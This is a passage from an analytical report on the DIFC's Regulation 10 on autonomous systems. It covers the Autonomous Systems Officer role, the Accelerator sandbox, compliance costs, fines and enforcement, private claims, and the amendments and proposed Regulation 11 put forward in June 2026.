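The current text does not forbid a firm from appointing its DPO as its Autonomous Systems Officer, and Malik writes that it may. Waystone was more cautious, advising firms to consider whether an existing employee could do the job once the Commissioner had issued guidance. The current rule favours combining the roles because the competencies it requires are close to a DPO's. A DPO may still do the job badly, since many can judge whether a notice is lawful but could not tell whether a model's accuracy has declined since its last test. The amendments proposed in June 2026 would require more technical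 expertise, so Hadef & Partners warn firms not to assume that their DPO will qualify.

### The Regulation 10 Accelerator

The Accelerator is a sandbox, a supervised setting for testing Systems against Regulation 10 and the principle of privacy by design, which means building data protection into a product from the start. It lets a firm find problems before a certifier or the Commissioner does. The DIFC opened it in what Waystone calls a soft launch. Firms that are developing, buying or using a System may apply by email.

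According to GCC LexAI's *DIFC Regulation 10 Accelerator Framework*, another AI-generated summary, an applicant must answer initial questions, supply a design document for the System and, if asked, sign a mutual non-disclosure agreement. In return, the applicant gets legal, technical, privacy and policy testing, which should show where the System falls short. Applicants can use the Accelerator on its own or in addition to another regulatory sandbox.

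The DIFC Innovation Hub started testing the Accelerator at a workshop that drew 99 attendees, according to the event page. The programme covered a case study, enforcement plans, and when to certify a System or appoint an ASO. The turnout suggests real interest, but the attendees did not necessarily represent 99 firms with high-risk Systems.

The event page advertises "WORRY FREE" testing, but the published descriptions do not support so broad a promise. They do not mention any immunity for a firm that discovers during testing that it has been using a high-risk System without a certificate. A non-disclosure agreement protects the firm's secrets but does not make past processing lawful. The descriptions also do not present the Accelerator as a substitute for certification, so a firm that does well may still have to pay for a full audit. The Accelerator is most useful to a firm that has not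 yet launched its System, because the firm can still change the design cheaply and has fewer past breaches to disclose.

### What compliance costs

There is little public evidence about cost. None of these guides gives a price for certification or the time it takes. The DIFC's FAQs list fees for notifying the Commissioner about data processing, but these apply whether or not a firm uses AI, so they don't show what Regulation 10 costs. A firm that the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) regulates pays $1,250 to register and $500 a year to renew, while a shop pays $250 and $100.

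No firm appears to have publicly objected to the compliance burden either. Hadef & Partners comes closest to criticism, writing that the proposed Regulation 11 would "relieve the compliance burden" on firms that work in several jurisdictions and already hold certificates from elsewhere, which implies that such firms may have to repeat work. Firms may have complained privately or in consultation responses.

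The burden therefore has to be estimated from the duties themselves. A bank with one high-risk System needs an impact assessment, evidence for the audit, a certificate and an ASO, besides the notice and register that other Systems also require. A large bank already has lawyers, model testers and a DPO, and Malik argues that firms that follow ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework have done much of the preparation. That is plausible, although Vanta sells software for this preparation.

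Small firms are worse off. Under the DIFC's regulations, businesses with fewer than 50 people lose their record-keeping waiver if they engage in High Risk Processing Activities. A ten-person lender that adopts a single AI credit model may therefore need full processing records, a DPO, an ASO and a certificate. It might reasonably decide to keep its loan officers instead of adopting the model.

The number of firms facing this choice is unknown. A survey by the DFSA, the zone's financial regulator, found that AI use among firms had risen from 33 percent to 52 percent. Regulation 10 therefore probably matters to far more firms than it did at first, but the survey does not count high-risk Systems. A fund manager that uses a chatbot to summarise meetings and a bank that uses AI to refuse loans would both count as users of AI, but only the bank is likely to need a certificate. The survey also does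 not cover the zone's many companies outside the DFSA's supervision, such as shops and law firms.

Supporters of certification think the trust it creates is worth the cost. According to Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates*, the framework and the Dubai AI Seal, a government scheme for identifying reliable AI companies, both show Dubai's intention to provide "a straightforward means of verifying service providers". That description fits the Seal better than the framework, because a DIFC certificate covers only one System, and a vendor with one certified product may also sell bad ones.

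The general argument for certification is still good. A loan applicant cannot inspect a bank's model, and a small bank may not be able to either, so both benefit if a competent outsider has inspected it. Regulation 10 also lets anyone affected by a System, including the applicant, ask for evidence that it meets the certification requirements. For high-risk Systems, certification seems worth a substantial cost, since a bad model can lead to thousands of people being refused loans or jobs before anyone notices. But the benefit depends on certifiers being willing to fail a System, and neither the DIFC nor the two known certifiers appear to have published how many Systems have passed or failed.

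## Enforcement and the amendments proposed in 2026

Regulation 10 has been binding on firms since 1 September 2023, but the DIFC did not plan to start enforcing it until early 2026. In June 2026, the DIFC proposed amendments to the regulation.

### When enforcement began

Waystone attributes the plan to the DIFC, which wanted firms to work towards certifying the appropriate Systems in the meantime. The guide does not cite the statement it relies on. The DIFC may have made the statement in person at its Accelerator workshop, where the programme included enforcement plans.

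Noqta's later news post, *Dubai's DIFC Tightens AI Data Rules as Regulation 10 Enters Full Enforcement* (2026), says enforcement began on 1 January 2026 and calls that day a compliance deadline. Noqta offers to review clients' AI systems. The post's only listed source is the DIFC's announcement of the June 2026 consultation. That announcement, reproduced in Mid-East.Info's *DIFC Announces Consultation of amended DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026), does not mention enforcement. Regulation 10 contains no deadline or transition period, and Mayer Brown's client note of 19 January 2026 does not report that enforcement had begun 18 days earlier. The date may be right, but the evidence supports nothing more precise than "early 2026".

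A rule in force is binding even before the regulator decides to enforce it. Under the DP Law, a firm that breaches a regulation contravenes the law itself, and the Commissioner may act against a firm that "has contravened" it, even if the breach has ended. A bank that ran an uncertified high-risk model throughout 2024 therefore broke the rule that year, and the start of enforcement did not change that. The bank could argue that it had relied on the DIFC's timetable, and the Commissioner might well accept this. A customer seeking compensation would have no reason to accept it, because the timetable concerned only the Commissioner's plans.

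If enforcement did start on schedule, it started while Mayer Brown was still expecting further guidance on high-risk Systems.

### What the Commissioner can do

Regulation 10 sets no penalties of its own and relies on those in the DP Law for controllers and processors.

Under the DIFC's text of the DP Law that predates the 2025 changes, if a refused loan applicant complains that a bank's credit model discriminates, the Commissioner may mediate, demand documents, or audit the bank's premises and equipment after reasonable notice. If the complaint is justified, the Commissioner may order the bank to stop using applicants' data in the model. Such an order could cost a bank that relies on the model more than a fine would. The Commissioner may also reprimand the bank publicly.

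The bank has 14 days to ask the Commissioner to review the order, or 30 days to appeal to the DIFC Court against the finding that it broke the law. In the appeal, it can rely only on material that the Commissioner already had. A bank that does not submit its fairness tests during the investigation may therefore be unable to use them later, so it has good reason to have the evidence ready before anyone complains.

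A schedule to the law sets maximum fines of $10,000 to $100,000 for certain contraventions, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). The Commissioner may also impose a general fine, which has no fixed maximum but must be proportionate to the seriousness of the breach and the risk of actual harm. If a firm objects to a fine, the Commissioner cannot collect it until the objection is resolved.

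Regulation 10 forbids anyone to offer a non-compliant System for commercial use, but the articles on orders and fines apply only to controllers and processors. A vendor that sells a credit model to a bank and never runs it may be neither. The Commissioner could order the bank to stop using a non-compliant model, but might have no direct way to stop the vendor from selling it to other banks.

### The fines of $25,000 to $50,000

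The DIFC changed some of the scheduled fines in 2025. It proposed the changes that February in its *Consultation Paper No. 1* (2025), enacted them on 8 July and brought them into effect on 15 July, according to the Dubai Media Office's *DIFC announces enactment of amendments to select DIFC legislation*.

Hadef & Partners' *An analysis of adopted amendments to the DIFC Data Protection Law* lists three fines, none of them for breaching Regulation 10:

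| Failure | Old fine | New fine |
|---|---|---|
| Not submitting the data protection officer's annual assessment | None | $25,000 |
| Not carrying out an impact assessment before high-risk processing | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Breaking the rules on sharing data with public authorities | $10,000 | $50,000 |

Noqta nevertheless summarises Regulation 10 as a regime "with fines from USD 25,000 per violation", which wrongly suggests that the fine for a missing AI register is at least that much. The scheduled amounts are ceilings, so the Commissioner can fine less, and the 2025 changes did not set an amount for a missing register. Bird & Bird's *DIFC enacts amendments to Data Protection Law* gives the same range, but to describe the 2025 changes to the DP Law, not the fines for breaching Regulation 10. It also describes one of the fined failures differently, as failing to notify the Commissioner of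 processing activities.

A bank that launches a high-risk credit model without an impact assessment could still be fined up to $50,000 under the DP Law, whether or not it complies with Regulation 10. For breaches of Regulation 10 alone, such as a missing register, the general fine seems more likely.

Baker McKenzie took the new amounts as a sign that the Commissioner intended to "continue with robust enforcement" of the DP Law. The amounts may worry a small advisory firm, but $50,000 is little to a large bank, which has more to fear from the general fine or an order to switch off its model.

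### Claims by individuals

DLA Piper's *Updates to the DIFC Protection Laws* (2025) considers the new right to sue a controller or processor that breaks the law the most significant of the 2025 amendments. The DIFC modelled this right on the GDPR. Hadef & Partners explain that people previously had to go to the Commissioner first, and could turn to the DIFC Court only if the Commissioner declined to act. But the older law already had an article that let people apply to the Court for compensation, so the amendment may mainly have made an existing remedy easier to use.

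The right to sue covers breaches of the regulations as well as the law, according to Kennedys' *The Dubai International Financial Centre amends the Data Protection Law*, so it can cover breaches of Regulation 10. A refused applicant could sue the bank over a model that breaches the rule, even if the Commissioner has shown no interest in the case. The applicant would have to prove a breach and some damage, which need not be financial under the older text. The breach would be easier to prove if the bank could not produce the certification evidence that Regulation 10 entitles the applicant to request.

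Kennedys note that such claims have become more common over the past five years or so in countries with GDPR-style laws. If the same happens in the DIFC, private claims could test Regulation 10's unclear wording sooner than the Commissioner does, because a judge would have to define a term like "users" to decide a case.

The 2025 amendments also made it harder for outside vendors to argue that the DP Law does not apply to them. The law covers firms based elsewhere that process data in the DIFC under "stable arrangements", and the DIFC deleted words that had excluded occasional processing. Hadef & Partners conclude that even a one-time contract may now bring a vendor under the law. The DIFC presented the change as a restatement of what the law had always meant.

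### The enforcement record

No commentator on Regulation 10 reports a fine, an order or a court judgment under it, and no published decision had been found by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the Commissioner has not acted, because the Commissioner can settle complaints through mediation and issue warnings privately, and the law allows but does not require public reprimands.

The silence deprives firms of guidance. By contrast, Chambers describes a finding against a company called Venture Rock by the data protection commissioner of Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), the UAE's other financial free zone. The commissioner blamed "human error from poor cybersecurity practices" and listed missing policies and inadequate safeguards. Other companies can check their own practices against such a list. DIFC banks would learn more about the fairness concept from a similar decision on a credit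 model than from another client note.

In October 2026 a regulator in the DIFC fined the Middle East unit of Moody's, the credit-rating company, Dh2.15 million (about $585,000) for inadequate safeguards after seven accidental data disclosures, according to The National's *Dubai regulator fines Moody's Middle East unit Dh2.15m over data breaches* (2026). The regulator appears to have been the DFSA, the zone's financial regulator, which does not enforce the DP Law, so the fine does not appear to be a Regulation 10 decision.

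### What the DIFC proposed in June 2026

The DIFC published Consultation Paper No. 3 of 2026 on 18 June and took comments for 30 days, until 18 July, which is the minimum period the DP Law normally requires. Gulf News (2026) reported that the paper was meant to make the framework clearer and more practical as AI spreads through financial services and other regulated sectors. Jacques Visser of DIFC Authority also stressed clarity.

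Lawyers largely accepted this description. Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner* (2026) grouped the DIFC with regulators in Singapore and the UK that were clarifying how existing duties apply to AI. Hadef & Partners (2026), who give the fullest account of the proposals, concluded that they refine Regulation 10 rather than restructure it. That is fair, but some of the proposals would add new duties as well as explain existing ones. Few of the proposals address a published complaint.

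The amendments would add "safety" to the five design concepts. Designers would need safeguards that identify how a System uses data, assess the risk of harm, including physical harm, and reduce biased outcomes. No commentator had asked for this. The bias requirement mostly repeats the existing concepts of ethics and fairness, but the physical harm requirement is new. For example, a reception robot that recognises visitors' faces processes personal data, and it could also knock somebody over. The Commissioner might then have to judge whether the robot moves safely, which has little to do with data protection.

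The current duty to give notice applies to "an application or website service", which suits phone apps better than physical devices such as robots. New guidance would require a device's notice to be accessible through a common means of interaction, such as a voice-controlled assistant. This would fill a gap that commentators had not raised. But the notice must also be comprehensive, and few people will listen to one that long read aloud.

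Hadef & Partners see the addition of the word "physical" to Regulation 10.3.1(d) as another sign of interest in robots. But the clause currently lists the kinds of harm that a data breach can cause, so "physical" may only mean bodily harm, as when a leak gives a stalker someone's address.

The proposed amendments would replace "principles" with "policy frameworks" in the clause on notices, so a bank could cite a wider range of outside documents. This supports the DIFC's "plug and play" argument, though citing a framework would still not prove compliance with Regulation 10.

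A related clause covers Systems for which no suitable code or framework exists yet. The firm would have to describe its privacy-by-design measures instead. The Commissioner and any advisory body could ask for an impact assessment, or convene a review and audit body to recommend improvements. This clause comes closest to solving the problem of the rule's first year, when no certification requirements existed. But it applies only to the notice, so it would not have lifted the ban on high-risk Systems.

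The proposal provides some of the guidance on the Autonomous Systems Officer (ASO) that Waystone was waiting for. The ASO would have authority comparable to a data protection officer's, and regulatory, technical and organisational expertise relevant to governing and certifying Systems. This should produce better officers, but it would make it harder for one person to be both ASO and data protection officer. Hadef & Partners do not mention any power for the ASO to stop a System.

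Under the proposed amendments, firms that do not need an ASO would still have to make someone responsible for compliance. No published complaint had called for this, and many firms would have little to change. Waystone's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2026) reports that nearly 90 percent had already assigned responsibility for overseeing AI. But 21 percent lacked clear accountability mechanisms, which suggests that some firms had named a person without deciding how that person would answer for mistakes.

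### Regulation 11 and outside certificates

The proposed Regulation 11 would let the Commissioner recognise accreditation and certification frameworks. Hadef & Partners think this may allow the DIFC to treat some outside certificates as equivalent to its own, so that a firm with a robustly certified System need not start a separate DIFC process from scratch. A bank that uses the same credit model in London and Dubai could then avoid a second full audit. Recognising outside certificates could also ease the shortage of certifiers. Nobody seems to have complained publicly about duplicate certification before the DIFC proposed this remedy.

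The saving depends on which frameworks the Commissioner recognises, and Hadef & Partners' account includes no list of them or criteria for recognition. If the Commissioner recognises only frameworks that examine individual Systems, few existing certificates may qualify. If the test is looser, firms could use certificates that provide little information about how a particular model affects people. In either case, a firm with a recognised certificate should still be responsible for compliance, because certification does not remove that responsibility under the DP Law.

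Regulation 11, the new regulation on certification, could also help resolve an inconsistency that commentators have missed. The DP Law describes participation in certification schemes as voluntary, while Regulation 10 makes certification a condition of some high-risk uses. A firm facing a fine for an uncertified System might argue that a regulation cannot require certification when the DP Law makes it voluntary. The Commissioner could reply that the voluntary schemes serve a different purpose, which is to help firms demonstrate compliance with the DP Law as a whole. Regulation 11 would be a sensible place to settle the point, although the DIFC has not presented that as one of its aims.

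On 17 November 2026 the DIFC announced that it was the first financial centre in the world to be certified under the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001:2023, according to Emirates 24|7's *DIFC becomes first financial centre to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* (2026). The certificate covers the use, production and provision of AI, as Emarat Al Youm's *«دبي المالي العالمي» ينال «الآيزو» في الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reported. Firms with the same certificate may hope that it will count under Regulation 11, but the DIFC's certificate concerns its own management of AI and does not mean that it recognises the standard for others. Recognition would also be awkward, because an ISO certificate does not cover individual Systems.

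### Still a proposal

By early December 2026 there was no sign that the DIFC had enacted the amendments or published any responses to the consultation, though it had reserved the right to publish them. Without the responses, it is impossible to tell whether banks, vendors or consumer groups objected, or whether anyone asked for changes that the DIFC had left out.

By early December, about four and a half months had passed since the consultation on the 2026 proposals closed, not much longer than the three and a half months Regulation 10 took to come into effect in 2023. The DIFC may also change the proposals before enacting them. In 2025 it consulted on extending the DP Law to firms anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the zone or monitor their behaviour, then left that extension out of the final law. A firm can reasonably start looking for an ASO with technical skills now, but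 it would be unwise to cancel a DIFC certification in the hope that Regulation 11 will make it unnecessary.
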